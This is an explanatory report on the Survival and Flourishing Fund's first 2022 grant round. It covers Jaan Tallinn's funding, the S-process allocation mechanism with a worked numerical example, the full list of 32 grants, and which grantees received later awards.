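# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's First 2022 Grant Round (SFF-2022-H1) and Its Published Allocations

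## What was the round, who paid for it and who advised on it?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held the SFF-2022-H1 grant round in the first half of 2022. Five evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, assessed applications from charities and advised a single donor, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, on how to divide his money among them. The published results list 32 grants, ranging from a few thousand dollars to $1,274,000 for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). Many of the recipients work on existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Grants also went to work on charter cities and vaccine development, and to a school for science and mathematics in Maine.

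### SFF and its legal form

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then decide where to give. It started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports existential risk research. BERI had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. He also co-developed the S-process (short for "Simulation Process"), the procedure and software that turn evaluators' judgments into grant amounts.

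SFF has a donor-advised fund in its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. Donors give up ownership of the money they pay in but can advise the charity where to send it, and the charity legally makes the final decision. That fits SFF's practice of calling its awards "recommendations", even when it states them to the nearest thousand dollars. Some recommendations go through other donor-advised funds, and a sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handles a few grants.

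In the first half of 2022, SFF in practice distributed Tallinn's money on other people's advice. It has grown a good deal since, and expects its 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as a second funder.

### Why Tallinn gives, and how much he had promised

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing program Kazaa. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and was an investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In the interview *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he said the argument that first persuaded him was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI good enough at designing AI could build a better version of itself, which could then do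 the same. He said he still gave the argument weight.

By early 2022 applicants could read on his website that the primary purpose of his philanthropy was to reduce existential risks from advanced technologies such as AI. He defended this choice using effective altruists' common test of whether a cause is important, tractable and neglected. He considered existential risk important almost by definition, since every other cause takes humanity's continued existence for granted. He thought it more tractable than a diffuse problem like global warming, because relatively few institutions produce most scientific and technological progress. He also considered it neglected, since it still attracted disproportionately little money after a decade of growth. He warned that he would probably pass over education, healthcare, the arts and most social causes because supporting them would draw his attention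 away from existential risk, not because he thought them unimportant.

These priorities guided the round, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says on its website that evaluators are free to back applications outside a funder's stated areas. Sometimes they do, so a grant to a mathematics school does not necessarily mean that Tallinn had changed his mind about education.

Tallinn had also publicly pledged, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, to give a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum depended on the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Fortune (2020) reported that he had donated cryptocurrency itself, giving the London company Faculty AI 350 ether and 50 bitcoin, together worth about $750,000 at the time.

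Tallinn had committed to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of one ether, which was $993.64 in 2022, making his commitment about $19.9 million. *Jaan Tallinn’s 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reports $23 million in "endpoint grants", his term for money that reaches the organisations doing the work and not an intermediary that grants it onward. *Jaan Tallinn’s 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $22 million the year before, against a commitment of $14.4 million. The pledge ended in 2024 with $51 million given against $42 million promised, according to *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

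Because the formula used the lowest price of the year, a crash could shrink the commitment even if the price later recovered. Nobody knew in the spring of 2022 how far the price of ether would fall. On 28 April, during the round, Tallinn wrote that if the price held, SFF's S-process alone could not handle the amount he would have to give. The round's grants totaled roughly $8.7 million, which would be a little over a third of his 2022 total if he paid them all within the year.

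### The timetable

The organisers expected to distribute between $5 million and $10 million by the end of June 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*. Applications were due by 28 February. Late applications were welcome, but the evaluators did not have to look at them.

Applicants who wanted some of their money quickly had an earlier deadline of 21 February. SFF intended to decide most of these requests by 7 March and to pay most of the expedited money by 7 April, nearly three months before the main grants were due.

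The announcement referred to SFF's "largest Funder in this round", as if SFF expected more than one, but the results list only Tallinn.

### Speculation Grants

The expedited money came as Speculation Grants, which are usually smaller grants that SFF makes before the main round has finished and later sets against the round's result. An individual with a budget from SFF approves each one without waiting for the recommenders. SFF called these individuals Speculation Grantors in 2022 and now calls them Speculators. For this round the limit was $200,000 per approving grantor, though SFF warned applicants to expect less.

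An applicant could exceed the limit by receiving more than one grant, perhaps from different grantors. The Language Model Safety Fund received $340,000 early, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists as two grants of $150,000 and $190,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the rule for setting an early grant against the round. If an organisation has already received $Y and the round recommends a total of $Z, SFF recommends a further payment of

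max(0, Z − Y).

Nine of the 32 grantees had already received Speculation Grants, which guaranteed them a minimum amount and counted toward any larger award. 1Day Sooner had received $75,000 and the round recommended $500,000, so it was due another $425,000. The Foresight Institute had received $80,000 and the round recommended only $15,000, so it kept the $80,000 and was due nothing more.

The grantors also had a stake in the outcome, though not a personal financial one. Each grant reduces a grantor's remaining budget, and the budget is then replenished based on how the grant is evaluated in the next round, by more or less than the grantor spent. In SFF's example, a grantor with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, which is later judged to be as valuable as $33,000 spent as well as the round's best dollar. If Tallinn has chosen to replenish budgets at three times that value, the grantor gets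 $99,000 back and has $249,000 to direct. SFF calls these adjustments "impact futures".

A commenter on SFF's forum notice *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* raised a possible flaw in this incentive. If a project's value cannot be scored below zero, a grantor who wants a bigger budget has reason to back a project that does harm on average but has, say, a one-in-ten chance of looking brilliant at the next evaluation. SFF's description caps how much a dollar can count for but does not say whether the value can be negative, so it is unclear whether the objection applies. It would matter most for projects that every other grantor had turned down, since one approval is enough.

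The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's case shows how much latitude the grantors had. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) invited readers of his blog to suggest uses for the $200,000 SFF had let him direct. He would advise SFF without ever holding the money. Under SFF's rules, recipients had to be registered charities in the United States or Britain; other countries were possible but difficult. Otherwise he could choose as he liked. He said he would not focus on AI risk, since others at SFF already covered it well.

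One reader, a former pupil of the Maine School of Science and Mathematics, recommended the school, and Aaronson called the pitch "exceedingly tempting". The school's foundation later appeared in the round's results with a Speculation Grant of $30,000, compared with the $5,000 the S-process recommended. In *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!*, Aaronson reported that he had split his allotment among groups working in mathematics and science enrichment. He very probably made the $30,000 grant, although SFF's lists do not name the grantor for each award.

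SFF began the programme in 2022 with about 20 grantors and $4 million between them. By February 2025, it had about 40 grantors with a combined budget of about $20 million.

### The recommenders

The main round relied on the judgment of five recommenders. SFF named only those who had agreed to be identified publicly and asked all five to protect the anonymity of any colleague who had requested it.

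A recommender may also approve Speculation Grants. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund later values those grants, it excludes that person's figures so that nobody evaluates grants they approved. But outsiders cannot check for ties between an anonymous recommender and the grantees.

SFF changes its recommenders regularly, so these five people's views are not standing SFF policy. Each recommender separately stated how valuable money would be to each applicant, instead of voting, and revised those figures after discussion with the others. SFF says it designed the process to generally favour applications that excite at least one recommender, rather than those that excite every recommender. It cautions that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

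Tallinn specified how far he wanted to defer to each recommender, and in this round he could make some final adjustments to the amounts. He also kept the right to make grants that the S-process had not endorsed.

### What SFF published

SFF's results take the form of a table with five columns.

The first, "Source", names the funder, which is "Jaan Tallinn" in all 32 rows. The column helps distinguish grants only in rounds with several funders.

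"Organization" is the group or project the money is meant to help, and "Receiving Charity" is the legal entity that receives it. For an established charity such as Rethink Priorities, the two are the same. A project without its own charitable status needs a host, so the Centre for Effective Altruism's American arm received the grant for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and the University of Toronto received the one for the Social Science Prediction Platform. Searching only the receiving charities would therefore give a misleading idea of what Tallinn was funding.

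Every entry in the "Purpose" column is "General support", with the project's name added where a host receives the money. No entry ties a grant to a particular piece of work.

Under "Amount", the main figure is what the S-process recommended, and the figure in brackets is any Speculation Grant the organisation had already received. If the bracketed figure is larger, it is the final sum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page has a combined table of all its rounds that shows only the final sum, so its figures differ from the main figures in this round's table for five grantees. The Foresight Institute, for example, has a main figure of $15,000 in this round's table and $80,000 in the combined table.

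An asterisk beside an amount marks a disendorsement, which is a recommender's public statement of disagreement with the grant. The round has only one, on the $100,000 for the Earth Law Center, and the combined table omits the asterisk. Readers cannot tell from the asterisk who objected.

SFF said the table contained "most" of the round's final endorsed recommendations, so it published 32 grants but may have recommended more. The table does not show which of the five recommenders favoured a grant, how many did, or how strongly. SFF let each recommender publish their own early and final figures, as long as they protected applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who had asked for it.

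## How did the S-process turn recommenders' judgments into grant amounts?

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's outline of the round, each recommender gave every application a marginal value function rather than a grant size. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant has already been allocated. Tallinn gave similar curves for deferring to each recommender. The software combined the two sets of curves so that everyone could see what the grants would be if Tallinn trusted one recommender more and another less.

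The finer detail comes from a long account of how the previous round, SFF-2021-H2, allocated $9.6 million. Its author, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, was one of that round's six recommenders. The settings may have differed in 2022-H1, and at least one part of the system did, since there were no Speculation Grants in 2021, according to *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024), which he wrote after serving as a recommender a second time.

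### Recommenders, conflicts and meetings

In 2021-H2, Tallinn drew up a list of candidates with some input from other funders and asked them whether they wanted to take part. He then picked the final group using a few rules of thumb and some deliberate randomness. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning participants.

The recommenders looked through the list of applications, declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them at the first meeting. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the rest of the discussion or fund the applicant. This hurts an applicant less than it would under a majority vote, because any other recommender can still fund it. Still, Mowshowitz had to sit out the decision on Lightcone, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, and believed his absence cost it a decent amount of money.

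Each recommender then made a first pass through the applicants and entered numbers. At the second meeting, they voted on which discussions would be most useful, using software that highlighted where they disagreed. After an optional extra meeting, they held a third, and their numbers became final near the end of it. Between meetings they read, interviewed applicants and revised their numbers. Towards the end, they worked mostly on numbers that could still change a grant.

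### The three inputs

Each recommender had three settings for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be useful at all, and the curvature of the line between those two points. By default the line was straight:

v(x) = v0(1 − x/L)

Here v0 is the value of the first dollar, L is the amount beyond which more money does no good, and x is the amount allocated to the applicant so far. If L is $1 million, the next dollar after the first $500,000 is worth half as much as the first dollar.

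The curvature setting bent this line. A recommender who wanted to give an applicant almost exactly $200,000 could set L at $200,000 and bend the line so that the value stayed high until it fell steeply near the end. Mowshowitz considered this a hack, and rather dishonest for anyone who took the inputs seriously as estimates of value.

The list also included a virtual applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for future rounds. Recommenders gave it a curve, as they did for the other applicants. Once a recommender valued holding above every remaining grant, the rest of their money went back to the funders.

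A recommender's numbers had meaning only relative to each other. If one recommender valued an applicant at 10 and another valued it at 5, the first did not necessarily think it twice as good, because they shared no common unit. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact should differ between applicants by factors of ten or a hundred, but nobody in his round entered such figures, and in practice the recommenders mostly ranked applicants.

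### Budgets and turns

The funders decided how much money each recommender would direct. In 2021-H2, the largest amount any recommender directed was about twice the smallest, or about three times the smallest when counting money that recommenders held back for later rounds. SFF's announcement for 2022-H1 gives no comparable figures.

Recommenders had to fill in their curves without knowing their budgets, so the curves had to make sense for both small and large budgets. This uncertainty remained in SFF's 2026 round, when a recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the total and its division were settled only at the very end, so even recommenders had little idea what an applicant would get. The recommender accepted that some of this is inevitable if the funder is to keep control.

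Once the curves and budgets were set, the software in effect cycled through the recommenders. On each recommender's turn, it put $1,000 of their budget towards the applicant with the highest current marginal value on their curves, and it continued until the money ran out. Distributing $9.6 million this way takes 9,600 turns. Mowshowitz describes the same procedure for 2024 and says that each choice takes account of where money has already gone.

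SFF's table for 2022-H1 gives only the figures that stood after Tallinn's final adjustments, so it is unclear what, if anything, he changed.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two recommenders, A and B, and three applicants, X, Y and Z. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. A sees no value in Z and B sees none in X. Their other curves are:

- A values X at 10(1 − x/400) and Y at 5(1 − y/200).
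- B values Z at 8(1 − z/400) and Y at 4(1 − y/200).

Both recommenders see what an applicant has already been allocated, whoever the money came from.

If A has a budget of 200 and B has 300, A spends every turn on X, whose first dollar is worth 10 to A, compared with 5 for Y's. When X has 200, its next dollar is worth 5 to A, the same as Y's first, but A has no money left. B funds Z until it also has 200, when its next dollar is worth 4 to B, the same as Y's first. B then alternates its remaining 100 between Z and Y to keep their marginal values equal. This keeps Z 200 ahead of Y, so Z ends with 250 and Y with 50.

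If Tallinn trusted A more, he might swap the budgets. B would then spend everything on Z, and A would have 100 left after bringing X to 200. A would divide that 100 equally between X and Y.

The table compares these results with those from averaging the two recommenders' curves and spending the same 500 as if one person held the average view. A recommender's zero for an applicant counts in the average, so the averaged first-dollar values are 5 for X, 4.5 for Y and 4 for Z. The money runs out when the next dollar would be worth about 2.23 at any of the three applicants.

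| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, with budgets A 200 and B 300 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Turns, with budgets A 300 and B 200 | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Averaged curves, 500 in total | 222 | 101 | 177 |

Y is the only applicant that both recommenders like, and it gets the least under every method. But averaging gives it twice as much as taking turns does. Under the S-process, an applicant gains more from one enthusiastic recommender than from several who moderately approve of it.

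The example also shows how a recommender could gain by misreporting their valuations. Suppose A and B have 300 each. With honest curves, X and Z get about 267 each and Y gets 67, with A and B each paying half of Y's share. If B reports no value in Y, A still gives Y 50, and B's whole 300 goes to Z. By B's real curves, this is about 2% better than the honest result. Mowshowitz wrote that such opportunities were abundant, because the person who funds a shared favourite has less left for their other priorities. He tried to enter honest figures anyway and believed that the others did too. Recommenders also had a selfish reason to be honest, since the funders could cut the budget of anyone who gamed the process and not invite them back.

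### One enthusiast against several supporters

SFF intends the process to work this way and describes it as "hits-based giving", which means backing long shots in the hope that a few big successes will make up for many failures. A committee that needs broad agreement would probably reject most long shots.

In Mowshowitz's own round, for example, the recommenders disagreed about how much money the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) could use, and it got the largest of the amounts they had in mind. ALLFED studies how to keep people fed after a nuclear war. It had estimated the annual probability of such a war by averaging the answers to a survey. A critic had pointed out that every year without a war is evidence for the lower answers, so the estimate should fall over time, but ALLFED had not changed it. This worried the recommenders, and Mowshowitz thought it cost ALLFED a substantial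 sum, at least in expectation. He did his own calculation, found that the work was still clearly worth funding, and applied only a moderate penalty. ALLFED later corrected its estimate after he had spent several hours on the phone with its director, and he was satisfied that it had acted in good faith.

Letting one person decide risks the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can take an action alone, it will happen whenever the most optimistic of them misjudges it. The S-process made this worse because recommenders could not give a project a negative value. One who thought a project dangerous had the same effect on its grant as one who thought it useless, unless they could persuade its supporter not to fund it. Several organisations that recommenders had at first meant to fund got nothing after colleagues argued that the organisations were harmful. But an AI project at the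 Foresight Institute was funded even though Mowshowitz thought it would do harm.

SFF's rules originally let any recommender keep a grant off the public list, although the grant would still go ahead. Mowshowitz worried that if he had this veto and did not use it, people would assume he approved of the grant. The six recommenders unanimously agreed to give up the veto. In 2022-H1, publicly disendorsing a grant did not stop it either.

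Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values to represent harm, with the other recommenders able to see them. He also suggested starting with organisations that most recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money. This would have helped Y in the example, since A and B would each give it 150 if they controlled the whole 500. SFF's outline for 2022-H1 mentions neither change.

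Averaging has a serious problem because it depends on a common unit, which the recommenders' figures lack. If A multiplied all of their figures by ten, the turn-taking results would not change, because A would still rank every possible next dollar the same way. Under averaging, X would rise to 348 and Y to 152, while Z would get nothing. Recommenders could therefore gain influence by entering bigger numbers. Mowshowitz had looked for a mathematical way to reward agreement, but every version he tried gave recommenders terrible incentives.

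SFF has since tried averaging on a small scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves were the equally weighted average of everyone else's. It directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in that round, including the entire recommendations for The Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab, a total of $194,000. Like Y, these three had enough support to do well on average, but no individual recommender valued them highly enough to fund them.

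Oliver Habryka, who has said on a podcast that he built the S-process in collaboration with SFF, gives a different reason for having several independent recommenders. In comments quoted in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, he argues that the staff of an ordinary foundation share a reputation and so have reason to present a united front to their donor. He says that recommenders with different worldviews criticise each other's evaluations, and the donor hears those criticisms. The post does not fully accept this argument, because recommenders who compete for a donor's trust also have reason to say what the donor wants to hear.

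### The reward for asking for more

Mowshowitz advised applicants to ask for lots of money, and the formula shows why. If a recommender's money runs out when the next dollar is worth m, an applicant with a straight-line curve ends up with

x = L(1 − m/v0).

For a given m, doubling L doubles the grant. An applicant can get this increase by persuading a recommender that it could use twice as much money, without becoming any better.

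In the worked example with budgets of 300 for A and 200 for B, suppose X convinces A that it could use 800 instead of 400. A still values X's first dollar at 10, but the value of each further dollar now falls half as fast. A therefore spends its full 300 on X, and Y loses its 50.

Recommenders could resist this by adjusting the settings, but Mowshowitz thought they fell far short of fully correcting for it. He regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, and blamed both the default curves and the institute's reasonable request. An organisation that raises more than it needs is also under pressure to spend the excess, because a large unspent balance makes the next grant harder to get.

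SFF was already planning to let recommenders enter any curve that never rises. Its 2022-H1 outline does not describe the shape of the curves, so it is unclear whether the change came in time for that round. By 2024 recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces. This let Mowshowitz give very high priority to an applicant's first $100,000 and little or none to anything beyond it. He also went through the applications specifically to avoid rewarding inflated requests. He guessed that asking for more still helped applicants slightly on average, though it had backfired with at least one recommender.

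More flexible curves can still misrepresent a recommender's views. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, an experienced recommender's curves in the 2026 round at first showed the value of extra money falling to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant. The recommender changed some of them after the author objected. A recommender from that round replied that the figures might have been theirs and had made more sense in context.

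### Pressure to be legible

Mowshowitz also thought the process favoured applicants who were easy to understand. Applicants benefited from fitting an existing cause, having a standard story about impact and knowing people the recommenders trusted. An organisation with a riskier or stranger plan had to overcome vague doubts about its competence, and a single negative impression could seriously hurt its chances. He reported that most of the money in his round went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, although SFF has no formal connection to the movement.

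He attributed much of this to lack of time. The recommenders had other jobs and could investigate only some of the applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each. Some six- or seven-figure grants had remarkably little research behind them. He proposed hiring people to do preliminary investigations and check facts before the recommenders began.

Recommenders could seek out unusual applicants. Mowshowitz invited Emergent Ventures India, a programme that makes grants to promising individuals, to apply after he realised this was allowed. But such invitations depended on a recommender having the idea and the time.

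SFF later added a filter, and by 2024 an application normally needed at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants to be sure of consideration in the main round. Mowshowitz said that this greatly raised the average quality, but he still had well over 100 applications to assess in the same amount of time as before. He admitted that people with the right connections kept their advantage and that he did not know how to fix it. His earlier advice had also made the job harder, because many applicants now asked for far more than they had ever spent and took care to tell a legible story.

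*SFF is very suboptimal* suggested that recommenders had not read any application in full in 2026. SFF's operator replied that recommenders had been asked to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they had divided the deeper investigations among themselves.

### More money than good options

In 2021-H2 Mowshowitz found that the recommenders had more money than good places to put it. Any one of them, allocating the whole sum alone, would have returned a substantial part to the funders. They came close to spending it all only because each had a somewhat different list of worthwhile applicants.

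This made the process closer to a pass-or-fail test than it appears from the curves. An applicant had to convince one recommender that funding it was better than holding the money, but it did not have to beat the other applicants. The size of its grant then depended heavily on how much it could plausibly spend. Mowshowitz attributed the surplus mainly to cryptocurrency, which had made several large donors rich.

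In 2024, Mowshowitz found more than twice as many applications, of consistently higher quality, and several organisations that wanted more than a recommender's entire budget. He had to turn down projects he would gladly have funded in 2021. SFF has not said how much money, if any, the 2022-H1 recommenders chose to hold back, so it is hard to tell how demanding their test was.

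## Which organisations received money, and how much?

The 32 grants total $8.723 million. The table lists them by final amount, using the figures the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for the round. The final amount is the larger of the S-process figure and any Speculation Grant. The last column gives the year of each grantee's most recent later award, according to the Fund's combined list, which runs to the 2026 main round.

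| Organisation | S-process figure | Speculation Grant | Final amount | Latest award since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $1,274,000 | – | $1,274,000 | 2023 |
| Alpenglow Group | $908,000 | – | $908,000 | 2026 |
| Nonlinear | $599,000 | – | $599,000 | – |
| Language Model Safety Fund | $582,000 | $340,000 | $582,000 | 2026 |
| 1Day Sooner | $500,000 | $75,000 | $500,000 | – |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $461,000 | – | $461,000 | 2024 |
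| Alignment in Complex Systems research group | $425,000 | – | $425,000 | 2026 |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | $400,000 | – | $400,000 | 2025 |
| Topos Institute | $397,000 | $50,000 | $397,000 | 2026 |
| Convergent Research | $389,000 | $100,000 | $389,000 | – |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $381,000 | – | $381,000 | 2026 |
| Social Science Prediction Platform | $346,000 | – | $346,000 | – |
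| Manifold Markets | $343,000 | – | $343,000 | 2023 |
| Charter Cities Institute | $261,000 | – | $261,000 | 2024 |
| Median Group | $250,000 | – | $250,000 | – |
| Laboratory for Social Minds, Carnegie Mellon University | $244,000 | – | $244,000 | – |
| Consequence Foundries | $168,000 | – | $168,000 | – |
| Rethink Priorities | $150,000 | – | $150,000 | 2025 |
| Earth Law Center | $100,000 | – | $100,000 | 2023 |
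| Foresight Institute | $15,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | 2026 |
| The Goodly Institute | $75,000 | – | $75,000 | – |
| Good Science Project | $70,000 | – | $70,000 | – |
| Generation Pledge | $70,000 | – | $70,000 | – |
| Sentience Institute | $50,000 | – | $50,000 | – |
| Existential Risk Observatory | $44,000 | – | $44,000 | – |
| AIES 2022 organizers | $38,000 | – | $38,000 | – |
| MSSM Foundation | $5,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | – |
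| AddisCoder | $5,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | – |
| Cave Exploration Society | $5,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | – |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $15,000 | – | $15,000 | 2024 |
| Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RADVAC) | $13,000 | – | $13,000 | – |
| MISE Foundation, Ghana | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | – |

### The ten largest grants

- Redwood Research did applied alignment research, which means testing ways to make real AI models behave as intended. The project it began in August 2021 tried to get a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury, as practice for preventing rarer and more serious failures.
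- Alpenglow was a British think tank that advised the government on extreme risks, including pandemics and AI. It later became known as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.
- Nonlinear aimed to research, fund and start AI safety projects.
- The Language Model Safety Fund, led by the AI researcher Ethan Perez, worked on misalignment in language models, where a model's behaviour departs from what its developers want.
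- 1Day Sooner represented people willing to join human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.
- The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built software for forecasts and for estimates that state how uncertain they are.
- The Alignment in Complex Systems group, based in Prague, studied how AI systems and people behave when many of them interact.
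- ALTER, an Israeli organisation, worked on research and policy concerning risks to humanity's long-term future, including those from AI and biotechnology.
- The Topos Institute applied category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures fit together, to the modelling of complex systems.
- Convergent Research set up focused research organisations, which are temporary teams that build a scientific tool or dataset too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company.

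Redwood had a larger funder than SFF. By mid-2022, it had received more than $9.4 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Nonlinear depended much more on SFF. The EA Forum lists only one other grant to it as of July 2022, $250,000 from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

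SFF's $582,000 grant to the Language Model Safety Fund went to a project that already had a funder. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists an earlier grant of $425,800 for salaries and equipment, and says that Perez planned to hire four engineers. Open Philanthropy lists the same grant, made in October 2021, under the name Fund for Alignment Research, and later announced a further $463,693. SFF's grant was larger than either of these.

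### Why SFF's totals differ

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the round's total as $8.063 million, but the S-process figures in the table add up to $8.588 million. Five Speculation Grants were larger than the S-process figures they replaced, which adds $135,000 and brings the total to $8.723 million. The 2022-H1 rows in SFF's combined list add up to exactly the same amount, so this is the best available figure for what SFF intended the grantees to receive.

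The announced total for 2022-H1 is harder to explain. It is $525,000 less than the sum of the grants, even before accounting for anything the Speculation Grants replace. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the grants add up to exactly the $9.609 million that SFF announced for that round.

SFF may have added grants to the list after working out the total. It warned in its announcements for both the previous and next rounds that more grants might appear later. The 2022-H1 list was public by June 2022, when the EA Forum's article on Redwood cited it, but the current version does not mark any row as a late addition. The amounts do not show which rows might have been added either, because many combinations add up to $525,000.

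Alternatively, SFF may have left out most of the money it had already paid. Subtracting all nine Speculation Grants from $8.723 million leaves $7.988 million, which is $75,000 below the announced total. 1Day Sooner's Speculation Grant was also $75,000, so the figures would match exactly if SFF had deducted every early grant except that one. This could easily be a coincidence, and the next round is evidence against this explanation. SFF announced a total of $10 million for that round. The grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) add up to $9.549 million, which rounds to $10 million, whereas leaving out the money paid early would give only about $8.9 million.

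The combined list has some inconsistencies in its 2022-H2 rows, but they don't affect the 2022-H1 rows. It shows $10,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, although a Speculation Grant of $13,645 should have replaced that figure. It also shows $50,000 less for Longview Philanthropy than the 2022-H2 announcement does.

### How SFF spread the money

The five largest grants made up 44% of the $8.723 million and the ten largest made up 68%. The median grant was $206,000. The 16 organisations in the smaller half of the list shared about 11% of the money.

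The money was still spread more widely than in the previous round, when SFF divided a larger total among only 17 organisations and the top five received 56%. Only Alpenglow and the Topos Institute received money in both rounds. Of the 32 grantees in 2022-H1, 11 had received SFF grants at some point since the first ones in 2019. The other 21 received about two-thirds of the 2022-H1 money.

SFF regularly changes its recommenders, which probably explains some of this turnover. An organisation that has just received a large grant also has less reason to apply again six months later. SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants.

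The nine Speculation Grants totalled $735,000, about 8% of the total for the round. Of this, $565,000 went to the Language Model Safety Fund, 1Day Sooner, the Topos Institute and Convergent Research as advances on larger awards. The Language Model Safety Fund's advance was more than half of its eventual award.

The other five grantees kept early grants totalling $170,000, although the S-process had recommended only $35,000 for them. It had recommended $5,000 each for four of them, the lowest amount in the round.

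### How much went to AI?

SFF did not sort the round's grants by cause, so any breakdown depends on how one classifies whole organisations. A strict count includes only the four grantees whose main subject was AI safety or AI ethics: Redwood, the Language Model Safety Fund, the Alignment in Complex Systems group and AIES 2022, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. Together they received $2.319 million, or about 27% of the round's total.

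Adding Nonlinear raises the share to about 33%. Including Nonlinear seems reasonable because its stated aim was AI safety. But it planned to fund and start projects as well as do research, and its grant does not show how it would divide the money.

Alpenglow, ALTER, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute worked on AI as well as pandemics and other dangers, so counting their grants in full would overstate AI's share, at about 49%. The true share is probably between a third and a half. Counting only technical research would give less than 27%.

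The same four groups and the Simon Institute, which worked on how international institutions handle long-term risks, received $1.748 million, or 20% of the round. Another 13% went to three projects concerned with prediction:

- the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute;
- the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of the results of social science studies;
- Manifold Markets, where users bet play money on future events.

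1Day Sooner and RADVAC, which developed a vaccine that people could make for themselves, received about 6% of the money. The remaining 27% went to 17 organisations with little in common, including the Topos Institute and a mathematics education charity in Ghana.

By this count, a little over half of the money went to organisations working directly on AI or on catastrophic risks in general, the areas closest to Tallinn's stated priority. Some of the rest may have served that priority indirectly. Better forecasting, for example, might help people notice and respond to a danger.

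### Who received money again?

Fourteen of the 32 organisations have received at least one later award, and together they received about two-thirds of the 2022-H1 money. Six of them were still receiving awards in 2026.

The Language Model Safety Fund, later renamed the Fund for Alignment Research and then FAR AI, received another $4.46 million in the rounds from late 2022 to 2024. In 2026, SFF recommended that Moskovitz give it $771,000 and Tallinn $7,000. Tallinn also pledged up to $97,000 in matching funds, which he will pay only if the organisation raises money elsewhere.

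Alpenglow had already received $1.013 million and $885,000 in the two rounds of 2021, and it received $1.083 million under its new name in 2024. In 2026, Tallinn awarded it $429,000, with up to $650,000 more in matching money.

Other grantees had much less predictable support. The Topos Institute got $653,000 in the second half of 2022, then $69,000 and $4,000 in the two rounds of 2023. In 2024 it received $213,000 through the S-process and $400,000 through SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. Funding for the Alignment in Complex Systems group fell to $58,000 in late 2023 and was $64,000 in 2024, but in 2026 SFF recommended $1.352 million for it from the two funders, before any matching money.

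The Foresight Institute's figures changed even more. The S-process valued it at $15,000 in 2022-H1 and recommended $769,000 from Tallinn alone in 2026. An organisation could not have used one round's figure to budget for the next. These differences do not show how much SFF's opinion of an organisation changed, because the amount it requested and its funding from others may also have changed.

The Simon Institute has received an award every year since 2024, including $400,000 in 2025. ALTER and Rethink Priorities last appear as grantees in 2025. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, the Charter Cities Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute last appear in 2024, each with a smaller amount than in some earlier rounds. Redwood and Manifold Markets each received more than $1 million in the first half of 2023 and have not appeared since. The Earth Law Center, whose 2022-H1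 grant a recommender had publicly disendorsed, received another $24,000 later in 2022.

Three of the ten largest grantees, Convergent Research, Nonlinear and 1Day Sooner, have received no further award. They may have applied and failed, found money elsewhere or never applied again. Convergent Research does appear in the 2026 list, but only as the receiving charity for two other projects, Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies.

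## What do the published figures show about each recommender's influence?

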